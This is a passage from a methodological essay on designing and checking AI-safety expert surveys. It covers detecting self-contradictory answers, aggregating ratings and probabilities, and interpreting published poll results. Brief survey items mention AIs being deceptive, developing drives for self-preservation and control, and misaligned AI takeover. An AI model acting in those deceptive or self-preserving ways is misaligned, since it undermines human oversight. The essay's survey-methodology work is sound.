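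A few changes would have made contradictions possible. One statement in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) was that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. According to a footnote in the forum version, this covered both animals and digital minds, and anyone who thought only one of them was neglected should agree. CaML could have turned this part-and-whole rule into a consistency check by asking separately whether the community neglects animals, whether it neglects digital minds and whether it neglects at least one of them. Anyone who accepted either part but rejected the whole, or rejected both parts but accepted the whole, would then have contradicted themselves.

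CaML also asked people to compare s-risk work with x-risk work, and research on AI suffering with research on AI consciousness. These two comparisons have no field in common. If CaML had instead asked people to compare each pair among three fields, it could have identified anyone who preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

Some links between statements depend on a rule that people dispute. One forum reader argued that AIs can't suffer unless they are conscious, which suggests adding "Current AIs are conscious" as a linked statement. But another reader, Vasco Grilo, doesn't believe that consciousness in the usual philosophical sense exists. Organisers can call a combination of answers impossible only for members who accept the rule that excludes it.

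The statement about neglect also produced the widest spread of answers on the forum. According to CaML, people who agreed tended to mean that the community neglects non-human suffering relative to the moral stakes. People who disagreed tended to mean that the subject gets more attention than common-sense views would give it. Both views can be true, so two statements, each with its own reference point, would have shown whether anyone disagreed.

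The scale had a similar problem. CaML told voters to treat their percentage of agreement as their credence, or how likely they thought the statement was to be true. But one statement was that animal suffering will not persist after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence). Miles Tidmarsh of CaML said that someone who expected 99.9% of the suffering to disappear should agree almost completely, even if they were certain that some would remain. The scale therefore measured how much suffering would end as well as how likely that was. Another voter took the statement about deceptive AIs to mean that they would hide something at least once, which seemed overwhelmingly likely. Tidmarsh replied that CaML meant the overall balance in strategically vital situations, and the voter concluded that "you were supposed to confabulate your own question to answer".

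CaML acknowledges that it did not separate neutrality from uncertainty. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), which reports an earlier round of polls, shows how the middle of a scale can mislead. One statement was that robust alignment requires intervening during pretraining, the first stage of training a model. A voter neither agreed nor disagreed, because they thought alignment should work with or without pretraining. Tidmarsh pointed out that this amounts to strong disagreement. Jasmine Brazilek of CaML also confirmed that "disagree" covered both people who thought later training was enough and people who thought the field needed an entirely new approach, so a panel could unanimously reject the statement without agreeing on anything else.

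Readers also objected to the choice of panel. Howie Lempel counted about five of the 14 panelists who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, one who focused on astronomical suffering (s-risks), and at least one more who was unusually concerned with suffering. He doubted anybody would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on these subjects. CaML accepted the criticism. It had introduced the panel just as researchers and left the caveat to the end, but later added that most of them focused on s-risks.

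A biased panel can still contradict itself, but the choice of members affects which majorities form. Suppose the seven researchers on Lempel's list averaged +3 on the value of s-risk work and the other seven averaged −0.6, which gives the published mean of +1.2. If people like the first seven made up only a tenth of the panel, the mean would be about −0.2. CaML added its clarifying notes in response to feedback from the panel, so the forum answered slightly different questions, which may account for some of the gap between the panel and the forum.

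### More of everything

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. In one question, respondents used a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more") to say whether the community should, on the current margin, direct more or fewer resources to each of several areas.

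Work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more of it. Work on "better futures" averaged +0.51. Work on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the classic concern of this community, averaged −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

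One reader suspected that attendees had answered two different questions. Some might have imagined that the total could grow and asked for more of everything, while others might have assumed a fixed total, so that more for one area meant less for another. The reader called this a wild guess, but one attendee's comment gives it some support. The attendee thought every area deserved much more than it was getting, and so had rated them mainly by how neglected they seemed.

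A points budget would have distinguished between the two readings. Suppose the community currently divides 100 points of effort among four areas, and Gita and Hugo answer both kinds of question.

| Area | Points now | Gita's rating | Gita's points, no limit | Gita's points, limit of 100 | Hugo's rating | Hugo's points, limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 40 | More | 50 | 35 | Less | 30 |
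| Human takeover | 20 | Much more | 40 | 30 | More | 30 |
| Bioterrorism | 20 | More | 25 | 20 | Same | 20 |
| Better futures | 20 | More | 25 | 15 | Same | 20 |
| *Total* | 100 | | 140 | 100 | | 100 |

Gita rated misaligned AI "more" and Hugo rated it "less", so they seem to disagree, and the average of their ratings implies no change. But with only 100 points to divide, both would cut it. Gita would also cut better futures, which she rated "more" too. Her ratings are still reasonable, since she may want the whole field to grow by 40%. Rating areas without a limit is a different question from dividing a fixed total, so organisers who want answers to both should ask first how the total should change and then how to divide 100 points.

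If organisers do use a rating scale, they can at least tell respondents that the total is fixed. They can then add to their list of impossible combinations any set of answers that rates one area "more" without rating another "less". Under that rule, at least the 43 attendees who wanted more work on human takeover would have had to name something to reduce. Finding out how many did would require their individual answers, because the averages don't show it.

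Organisers also have to take care when they combine budgets. If every member's points add up to 100, the averages do too, but the medians may not. For example, if three members divide their points 60/20/20, 20/60/20 and 20/20/60, the median for each area is 20, so the medians add up to only 60.

One survey question did limit attendees' choices, letting them pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy work ranked near the top, while only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth. The limit forced attendees to set priorities, but their answers still didn't show what they would cut.

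A budget works only if its categories don't overlap. One attendee considered digital sentience part of better futures, and someone with that view wouldn't know which of the two categories to give the points to. Organisers also have to say what a point represents. Many attendees thought the field was short of talent rather than money, so a budget in dollars could give different results from a budget in researchers' time.

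### How much precision is worth the effort

CaML asked forum readers to spend less than five minutes on 15 polls, or about 20 seconds on each. Grilo thought the questions needed much more detail before anyone could give a probability. For instance, "Benchmarks will become useless" could mean 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks, current or future ones, and different degrees of uselessness. Depending on the definitions, Grilo could answer anywhere from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Grilo suggested clarifying each question until it was fit for Metaculus, a forecasting site with detailed rules for deciding how a question turned out. Grilo accepted that this would put people off, but planned to give the existing results very little weight.

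Jonah Woodward, replying for CaML, agreed that clarity and accessibility might conflict. Tidmarsh defended some of the vagueness, explaining that CaML had deliberately left "research on AI consciousness" to mean roughly what people usually mean by it, because a narrower definition would have made voters also consider how to divide resources within the field. But another voter reported having to change an answer "quite a lot" after learning from a comment what CaML had meant.

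Loose wording is good enough for a rough picture of opinion, but not for finding contradictions, because two readings of the same word can look exactly like a contradiction. The sensible compromise is to word the linked statements carefully and leave the rest loose. A panel member can read six carefully worded statements in only a few minutes.

The summit survey's organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and told attendees to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Some attendees could then explain exactly what drove their answers. One, for example, would have given dates one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer-based jobs.

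The organisers also asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, and the median answer was 25%. Attendees understood disempowerment in different ways. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, and another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Asking separately about extinction, disempowerment and either of the two would have taken perhaps a minute longer. It would also have allowed a check for contradictions, since neither outcome alone can be more likely than "either of the two".

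### Asking a language model to find the links

Language models can propose links between statements, and researchers have tested them on similar tasks, mostly using prediction markets, where people bet on questions that often overlap. For example, if a bet that J.D. Vance will win the 2028 US presidential election pays out, a bet on a Republican victory must pay out too.

Early results from using language models to find logical links between statements were poor. For *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), researchers first tested a fairly small DeepSeek model on 128 prediction markets whose internal logic they already knew, and it got 101 right. The model then compared 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections, and 374 pairs remained after an automatic filter. When the researchers checked these by hand, only 13 met their strict definition of a link. Many of the others were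 related more loosely, such as the winner of a swing state and the winner of the presidency. In others, the model had confused different contests, such as the popular vote and the electoral college.

Gebele and Matthes did much better by giving a model the full rules of each market and asking it whether two markets were equivalent or one implied the other. They report a false-positive rate below 2% on 1,000 cases that one person labelled independently. Most of the remaining errors were missed links. A questionnaire of 14 statements has 91 pairs, so a similar error rate would produce at most about two false links, which a person could check in minutes.

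A proposed link may also be an association rather than a rule. Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, had a model look for related markets and found that the prices of linked pairs moved together slightly more than those of comparison pairs. This suggests the links were meaningful, but prices can move together without one event implying the other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used a model for a more modest task, scoring from 0 to 10 whether two questions were worth combining.

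Context can help a model avoid false alarms when it checks for contradictions. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, planted 100 contradictions in a local government's staff policies. When GPT-5.1 checked suspicious pairs of clauses without the surrounding text, it found 81 of the contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. With the surrounding text, it found 76 and raised five false alarms. Two other models that searched whole documents at once found most of the contradictions within them, but fewer than 14% of the conflicts they reported were real. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), only 9.1% to 26.3% of the contradictions that models reported in privacy policies were real. Organisers should therefore ask a model about one pair of statements at a time, and include the definitions and footnotes.

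Checking pairs has a serious limitation for panels, though. In the six-statement example, it would find the four impossible combinations that involve *Pause*, *Release* and *Long pause*. It would miss the two that involve *Danger*, *Weak safeguards* and *Rule*, which are the only ones a majority vote can produce when every member is consistent. The organisers have to identify combinations like these themselves, from the reasoning behind the decision. Once they have written them down, a short program can test all 64 possible sets of answers without a language model.

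## Finding contradictions in agree-disagree ratings

Suppose two seven-member panels use a five-point scale to rate three of the earlier statements: P (the model has crossed a capability threshold), Q (its safeguards are inadequate) and R (the developer should hold deployment). Both panels have agreed that R is true if P and Q are both true, and false otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, every member answers either 4 ("agree") or 2 ("disagree").

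| | P | Q | R | Do these members follow the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A: three members | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Panel A: two members | 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Panel A: two members | 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| *Panel A: mean* | 3.43 | 3.43 | 2.86 | |
| Panel B: four members | 4 | 4 | 2 | No |
| Panel B: one member | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Panel B: two members | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |
| *Panel B: mean* | 3.43 | 3.43 | 2.86 | |

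In each panel, five members agree with P, five with Q and three with R, so the panels have the same means. They also have the same standard deviations, 0.90 for P and Q and 0.99 for R. The majority results break the rule in both panels, but no member of Panel A breaks it, while six of the seven members of Panel B do. Four of those six would release a model that they think has crossed the threshold and has inadequate safeguards. The other two would hold back a model that they think has neither problem.

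The totals would be the same even if all seven members had broken the rule. For example, four could have answered yes-yes-no and the other three yes-no-yes, no-yes-yes and no-no-yes. As with Ada's and Dan's panels, only the rows show how many members contradicted themselves.

### Checking the rows

The organisers first need to keep the answer profile, with separate codes for "neutral", "don't know" and skipped questions. They then classify each rating as accept, reject or undecided. On a five-point scale, a natural choice is to count 4 and 5 as accept, 1 and 2 as reject, and everything else as undecided.

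Next they compare each row with the list of impossible combinations they drew up before the survey. A row is incoherent if every way of filling in its undecided answers produces an impossible combination. If someone accepts R and rejects P, their row is incoherent whatever they think about Q, because R requires P. Someone who accepts P and Q but is undecided about R could still accept R, so their row is only incomplete.

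The organisers should then repeat the check with other cut-offs, because the result can depend on them.

| Member | P | Q | R | Only 5 accepts, only 1 rejects | 4–5 accept, 1–2 reject | 4–5 accept, 1–3 reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5 | 5 | 1 | Incoherent | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| Karim | 4 | 4 | 2 | Undecided on everything | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| Lena | 4 | 4 | 3 | Undecided on everything | Incomplete | Incoherent |

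Iris contradicts herself at every cut-off. Lena does so only if the organisers treat her neutral answer as a rejection, which isn't a good reason to accuse her of inconsistency.

Mild ratings that seem contradictory can also be reasonable. If Lena is 75% sure of P and 75% sure of Q, and thinks the two are unrelated, she should be about 56% sure that both are true, so "neutral" is a reasonable answer on R. If Karim is only 60% sure of each, he should be 36% sure of both, and might reasonably disagree with R. The form should therefore define "agree" as either "I accept this as true" or "I think this is more likely than not". The check works as intended only with the first definition.

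Theorists usually skip this step. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (2016) uses an "integrity constraint" to filter out impossible sets of answers, much as the organisers' list does. It then defines a profile as a collection of complete and consistent rows. Panel B's answers are not a profile by that definition. Organisers who apply such a method to real answers first have to check that every row is complete and consistent.

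After checking the members' rows, the organisers write one more row for the panel's majority answers and test it in the same way. They should decide in advance whether a majority means more than half of all members or more than half of those who took a side. Leaving out undecided members is risky because the majority answers can then include two statements that can't both be true, even if no member accepted both. Suppose two members of a seven-member panel accept "A pause should be the government's top priority" and one rejects it. Two others accept "Licensing should be the government's top priority" and a different member rejects that. If all the other answers are "don't know", both statements win by two votes to one. Requiring four votes out of seven would have prevented this.

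The report should then give the number of incoherent members and the number of minimal inconsistent sets in the majority answers. Panel A has no incoherent members and one such set, while Panel B has six incoherent members and one set. The report should also list the statements in each set, give the number of rows too incomplete to check, and show whether the counts change with the cut-off.

### Finding the statements that clash

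With three statements, it is easy to see which answers conflict. On a longer questionnaire, the organisers can start with all the answers in an inconsistent row and cross them out one at a time. If the remaining answers still conflict, the crossed-out answer stays out; otherwise it goes back in. Once the organisers have tried every answer, those that remain form a minimal inconsistent set.

A satisfiability solver, a program that checks whether a list of logical statements can all be true, can do the same for a long questionnaire. Computer scientists call the result a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Kabir and Meel (2025), in *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes*, give a small example that translates easily into panel terms. Suppose a panel accepts these four statements:

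- The model is dangerous.
- The model is not dangerous.
- The safeguards are weak.
- It is not the case that the model is dangerous and the safeguards are weak.

The first two statements form one minimal inconsistent set, and all but the second form another. Organisers who start by crossing out "The safeguards are weak" will find only the pair, while those who start with "The model is not dangerous" will find only the set of three. To find both sets, they have to repeat the search in different orders or use a program that lists every set. They can then also see that dropping "The model is dangerous" would remove both conflicts.

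Listing every minimal inconsistent set can become impossible for a long questionnaire. The maximum number of sets is 252 for 10 answers, 184,756 for 20, and more than 126 trillion for 50. A typical panel's answers should contain far fewer. Many programs, including the one by Kabir and Meel, find as many sets as they can within a time limit.

The number of minimal inconsistent sets, which researchers sometimes use to measure inconsistency, can mislead when comparing panel members. In Panel B, the two members who accept R but reject P and Q have two sets each, because R conflicts with each rejection separately. The four who accept P and Q but reject R have one set each. Yet changing a single answer would make any of the six consistent. Adding a reworded copy of a statement can also increase the number of sets without anyone becoming more confused.

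### Using the strength of the ratings

Sorting ratings into accept, reject and undecided treats "agree" and "strongly agree" alike. To keep the difference, organisers can treat the agreed rule as a hard constraint, which the final answers must satisfy, and the ratings as soft constraints, which those answers can override for a penalty. For example, the penalty might be one point for overriding "agree" or "disagree", two points for "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", and zero for a neutral answer.

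The smallest change that makes a member's row consistent then measures how incoherent the row is. Iris's row needs a change of two points, Karim's one and Lena's none. Panel A's rows need no changes, while Panel B's need six points in total, one for each of its six incoherent members.

The organisers can also look for the consistent set of answers that overrides the fewest points across the whole panel. Panels A and B give the same result.

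| Consistent set of answers | Answers overridden on P | On Q | On R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept P, Q and R | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Accept only P | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Accept only Q | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Accept none | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |

Accepting all three statements departs least from the panel's ratings, so the result of this method would be to hold deployment. But the calculation uses only the totals for each statement, so it can't distinguish a panel with no incoherent members from one with six. The result is also always consistent, so a report giving only that result would not show the contradiction.

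Finding the consistent set of answers that changes the panel's answers least can be very hard when there are many linked statements. Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo use solvers designed for such optimization problems in *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, and provide their code. A panel with only six yes-or-no statements doesn't need these solvers.

The bigger problem is deciding how many points each answer is worth, because a five-point scale puts answers in order but doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose the four members of Panel A who reject R had chosen "strongly disagree". If a strong answer counts for two points, the penalty for accepting all three statements is 12 points, while the penalty for accepting only P or only Q is still ten, so the developer could release the model. If a strong answer counts for 1.25 points, the penalty for accepting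 all three is nine, and the developer should hold. The advice changes at 1.5 points, and the organisers can't tell from the members' answers whether a strong answer should count for more or less than that. Averaging ratings requires a similar assumption, that the step from 3 to 4 is equal to the step from 4 to 5.

### Working backwards from published percentages

Outsiders often have only the percentages for each statement. They can still work out the minimum share of people who accepted every statement by adding up the shares who didn't accept each one, as in the earlier check for inconsistent members, and subtracting the total from 100%. If 98% accept one statement, 95% another and 90% a third, the shares who didn't accept them are 2%, 5% and 10%. These add up to 17%, so at least 83% accepted all three. At most 90% did, because only 90% accepted the least popular statement.

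The survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) is a good test case. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what laboratories trying to build AGI should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement.

For each of seven statements, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed. The statements were that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use powerful models, hire external teams to attack them, monitor deployed systems, and review research for possible harms before publishing it. At most seven people did not agree with all seven statements, so at least 44 of the 51, or 86%, did. This minimum is more useful than seven separate figures of 98% to someone who wants to turn the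 practices into a single set of rules.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the list grows. Among the statements that everyone answered, at least six people must have agreed with all of the 18 most popular, but it's possible that nobody agreed with all of the top 19, even though each had at least 86% support. The guarantee also depends on the cut-off for agreement. Between 38 and 47 people strongly agreed with each of the seven statements above, but it's possible that nobody strongly agreed with all seven.

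The number of people who answered each statement can also make a big difference. Twenty of the statements were optional, and only 36 to 39 people answered each of them. For example, 38 of 39 agreed that labs should have a plan for security incidents, and 36 of 37 agreed that labs should keep testing models for dangerous capabilities after deployment. Because different people may have skipped each question, we can be sure only that at least 25 people answered both and at least 23 agreed with both. The two agreement rates, both about 97%, therefore don't establish that at least 95% agreed with both.

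"Don't know" answers can also mislead. Schuett and colleagues included them when calculating percentages but not means. Only 57% of respondents agreed that labs should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, a formal system for managing risk across an organisation. But a quarter said they didn't know, and 76% of the rest agreed.

If a report gives only means, the guarantee is even weaker. On this survey's scale, from −2 to +2, anyone who doesn't agree gives a rating at least two points below the maximum. A mean of 1.90 is 0.10 below the maximum, so at most 5% of those who gave a rating didn't agree. For the five statements with the highest means, this method guarantees only that at least about 57% agreed with all five, whereas the published counts guarantee at least 90%.

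Respondents could consistently agree with all 50 statements, so high joint support doesn't reveal a contradiction here. One of the statements is a rule, and 47 of the 51 respondents agreed with it. It says that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the survey had no questions about whether a particular model had such capabilities or whether its developer should pause, so nobody's answers could conflict with the rule. If 30 respondents had said that a certain model was dangerous enough and 30 had said that its developer should continue, at least five would have contradicted themselves by giving both answers while agreeing with the rule.

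*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. By the same method, at least 20% agreed with both statements if the same people answered both questions. This result is more puzzling, but it need not be a contradiction, because someone might think that other people exaggerate the risk and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is worth worrying about.

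Two other statements conflict more directly. In the same survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Because these percentages add up to only 88%, anywhere from 0% to 37% of respondents could have agreed with both. Finding the actual overlap requires each respondent's answers to the two statements.

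Schuett and colleagues posted their data online, without respondents' demographic details or written comments. When each respondent's ratings are available, counting the people who contradicted themselves is better than calculating limits on that number from the percentages.

### How the AI Safety Index combines grades

The rows are confidential in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on reducing large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies from A+ to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The experts graded only the areas that matched their expertise and could decide how to weight the evidence within each area. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores for an overall score.

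A company's grades in different areas can't contradict each other, because a company may be good at testing and bad at governance. But the two rounds of averaging can produce a ranking that every reviewer's grades contradict. In this invented example, Nora grades two companies in two areas, while Omar grades the same companies only on risk assessment.

| | Company X: risk assessment | Company Y: risk assessment | Company X: governance | Company Y: governance | Company X: average | Company Y: average |
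|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | A (4.0) | D (1.0) | D (1.0) | B (3.0) | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Omar | B (3.0) | B− (2.7) | | | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| *Combined* | 3.50 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.43 |

Both reviewers give Company X the higher average, but the combined score puts Company Y ahead. Omar's grades dilute Nora's high opinion of X's risk assessment, while her low opinion of its governance counts in full. Nothing suggests this happened in the real index, but outsiders can't rule it out without the individual grades. The institute could help by publishing how many reviewers graded each area and, for each pair of companies, how many reviewers' own averages match the final order.

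The letter grades also depend on cut-offs. The published scores show that a company receives a letter only once its score reaches that letter's value. OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. If four reviewers graded an area, one of them raising OpenAI from C to B− in that area would have been enough to raise its overall grade to C+.

The cut-off also affects one of the index's main findings, that xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The lowest passing grade, D−, is worth 0.7. If the institute had instead given each company the letter closest to its score, only Mistral would have failed. Neither method is wrong, but anyone who uses "this company failed" as a premise should check the score as well as the letter.

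### People who agree with everything

Some people tend to agree with any survey statement. If a panel rates only P, Q and R, a member with this tendency would agree with all three and pass the consistency check. The three members of Panel A who did so may have thought carefully about the rule, or they may just tend to agree. A reversed statement, like *Release* in the earlier questionnaire, would help distinguish these explanations.

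The survey by Schuett and colleagues had no reversed statements. All 50 said that labs should do something, or at least strongly consider it, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were disagreements. The researchers suspect that the statements' abstract wording increased agreement, because respondents didn't have to say exactly how a lab should carry out each practice. The results show broad support for the general ideas, but without reversed statements, we can't tell how much of that support comes from a tendency to agree.

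Field's survey included statements for and against concern about AI safety. On a five-point scale, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated and 4.71 for the claim that researchers should be concerned, so they clearly weren't agreeing with everything. Academics averaged 3.27 and 3.95, and people in industry 3.57 and 3.71, so both groups leaned towards agreeing with both claims. They may hold moderate views, or they may tend to agree with whatever statement they're given. The two claims aren't exact opposites, so we can't tell which from the survey.

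### Protecting members' privacy

Publishing the rows would let anyone repeat these checks, but it could identify the members. Six statements rated on a five-point scale allow 15,625 different rows, so in a panel of seven, each row will probably be unique. Someone who knows a member's views on two or three statements may be able to find that member's row and learn their other ratings.

Removing names may not keep answers anonymous, especially when a report breaks them down by group. Schuett and colleagues took care to keep names separate from answers, and 33 of their respondents agreed to be listed publicly. But the published averages show that every academic who rated the statement about security incident plans chose "strongly agree". Revealing this is harmless for such an uncontroversial statement, but it wouldn't be if the question were whether a respondent's own employer should stop training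 a model.

Totals alone can reveal members' answers to one another. Ada, from the earlier three-person panel, voted to hold back the release. When she sees that only one person did, she knows how Ben and Carla voted.

A reasonable compromise is to let someone outside the panel check the rows and publish only the statements that clash and the number of members who contradicted themselves. This person can also keep the list linking names to rows and ask members about possible slips. In a very small panel, even the number may identify people, as it does when all three of three members contradicted themselves. The organisers should therefore tell members before the survey exactly what they will publish and who will see the rows.

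## Testing and combining probabilities that may not fit together

Lena was 75% sure of each of two statements but neutral about their combination. A five-point scale couldn't show whether those judgments were inconsistent. Probabilities can show this, because the probabilities of two statements limit the probability of their combination.

Another member, Petra, gives an 80% chance to P (the model has crossed a capability threshold), 70% to Q (its safeguards are inadequate) and 40% to "P and Q are both true". No two of these answers conflict. To test all three together, we list the four combinations of P and Q being true or false and work out the probability her answers imply for each.

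| Possible world | Weight implied by Petra's answers |
|---|---|
| P and Q are both true | 0.4 |
| Only P is true | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Only Q is true | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 |
| Neither is true | 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1 |

A weight can't be negative, so Petra's answers are incoherent.

### The test in general

For a longer questionnaire, the organisers list every combination of true and false statements that their list of impossible combinations does not rule out, and treat each as a possible world with an unknown weight. Each of the member's answers gives one equation, in which the weights of the worlds where the statement is true add up to the stated probability. The member's probabilities are coherent if some set of non-negative weights adds up to 1 and satisfies all the equations.

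Finding such weights is a *linear programme*, a standard problem that a spreadsheet's solver can handle. The earlier six-statement questionnaire about a March release allows 23 combinations, so it needs 23 weights and seven equations, one for each answer and one for the total.

Twenty statements with no logical rules linking them would have more than a million combinations of true and false. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues write in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that checking coherence is at least as hard as checking whether a list of logical formulas can all be true, so long and heavily linked questionnaires may take too long to test. A small panel's questionnaire is rarely that long.

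Rounding causes more trouble in practice. Someone who thinks three outcomes are equally likely may write 33% for each, and the total of 99% fails the test. The organisers can avoid this by replacing each answer with a narrow range, such as 32.5% to 33.5%, and checking whether any set of weights fits all the ranges. If members tend to answer in steps of five percentage points, the ranges should be wider.

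### Limits on "at least one" and "all"

Some common questions don't require a solver. Suppose a member gives a 10% chance that misuse will cause an AI catastrophe this decade, 8% that loss of control will, and 5% that an AI-driven war will. The chance of at least one of these must be at least 10%, the largest of the three figures, because a misuse catastrophe alone would be enough. It also can't exceed their sum, 23%. If the figures added up to more than 100%, the upper limit would be 100%.

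The probability of at least one catastrophe can be as low as 10%, if the other two could happen only alongside the first, or as high as 23%, if no two could happen together. If the three are independent, it is about 21%. A member who answers 7% has contradicted their own estimates. One who answers 30% may have done so too, or may have been thinking of AI catastrophes in general, including ones with other causes.

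The probability that several statements are all true also has limits. It can't exceed the probability of the least likely statement, and its minimum follows from the arithmetic used earlier on published percentages, with possible worlds in place of respondents. Petra gives P a 20% chance of being false and Q a 30% chance, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 50%. She should therefore give "both" a probability between 50% and 70%.

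For any statement, a solver can find the lowest and highest probabilities that a member's other answers allow. This range is useful when following up, because asking "Your other answers put this between 50% and 70%. Which answer would you change?" is better than saying "Your answers are incoherent."

### Why incoherence is a fault

One traditional argument concerns betting. If Petra thinks P has an 80% chance, she should consider 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if P is true. At her own prices, someone could sell her a ticket on P for 80 cents and one on Q for 70 cents, and buy a ticket on "both" from her for 40 cents. She has then paid a net $1.10. If P and Q are both true, she collects two dollars and pays out one. If only one is true, she collects a dollar, and if neither is true, she gets nothing. She loses at least ten cents whatever happens.

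Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) points out that anyone who quotes prices in a market has a direct reason to avoid one. The argument is weaker for an adviser who isn't betting and could refuse the bets.

A second argument concerns accuracy. Forecasters often measure error with the *Brier score*, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each statement and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. If someone gives A 50% and "not A" 60%, the closest coherent answers are 45% and 55%.

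| | Score for 50% and 60% | Score for 45% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.610 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| A is false | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.410 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The coherent answers score better in both cases. Hess and Levine present a general theorem that Predd and several co-authors proved in 2009. For any incoherent set of probabilities, the nearest coherent set scores better no matter how things turn out. The theorem holds for every scoring rule that rewards people for stating their real probabilities, provided that "nearest" is defined by the measure of distance that matches the rule.

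This guarantee covers only the total score, so a single answer can get worse. If A is true, lowering its probability from 50% to 45% makes that answer less accurate, but the change to "not A" more than makes up for it. The total gain can also be tiny, as it is here. The theorem only compares a person's answers with a corrected version of the same answers, so it gives no reason to think that a coherent person is more accurate than an incoherent one.

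### Averages, medians and multiplied steps

If every member is coherent and answers every question, the panel's averages are coherent too. Each member's answers come from some assignment of probabilities to the possible worlds, and averaging those assignments gives another valid assignment, which produces the averaged answers. This also holds for a weighted average, as long as each member's weight stays the same across statements.

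A panel's averages can be coherent even when its members' probabilities are not. If one member gives 60% to both A and "not A", and another gives 40% to both, their averages are 50% for each, which add up to 100%.

When experts skip questions, averaging their probabilities can produce a contradiction even if each expert is coherent. Predd and colleagues (2008) state in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* that averaging requires coherent experts who answer every question. In an example from their earlier paper, three coherent experts each skip one of three questions, which ask for the probability of p, of q, and of both together. Alice gives 75% to p and 20% to q, Bob gives 60% to p and 40% to both, and Chris gives 0% to q and to both. The averages are 67.5% for p, 10% for q and 20% for both, so p and q together come out more likely than q alone. Many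 AI panels reasonably let members skip questions outside their expertise, and their averages can contradict each other in the same way.

Many organisers prefer medians because one extreme answer can't move them far. But, as with the points budgets, the medians may not add up to 100% even if each member's answers do. In this example, three members judge what would cause the first AI catastrophe, if there is one, and all agree that the cause must be exactly one of three things.

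| | Misuse | Loss of control | Accident | Misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Second member | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Third member | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| *Mean* | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| *Median* | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

The medians for the three causes add up to 30% instead of 100%. They are 10% for misuse and 10% for loss of control, but 90% for one or the other.

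Medians preserve links between two statements. If every member thinks a catastrophe by 2035 is at least as likely as one by 2030, the median probability for 2035 will be at least as high as the median for 2030. But medians can contradict each other when three or more statements are linked, as majority votes can. Organisers who publish medians should therefore warn readers not to add or subtract them, and print the means alongside.

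Averaging can also produce inconsistent probabilities when an event requires several steps. Suppose an attack succeeds only if two independent steps both succeed. One member gives each step 90%, so the whole attack gets 81%. Another gives each step 10%, so the whole attack gets 1%. Their average for the whole attack is 41%, but their average for each step is 50%, so a reader who multiplies the published step averages gets 25%.

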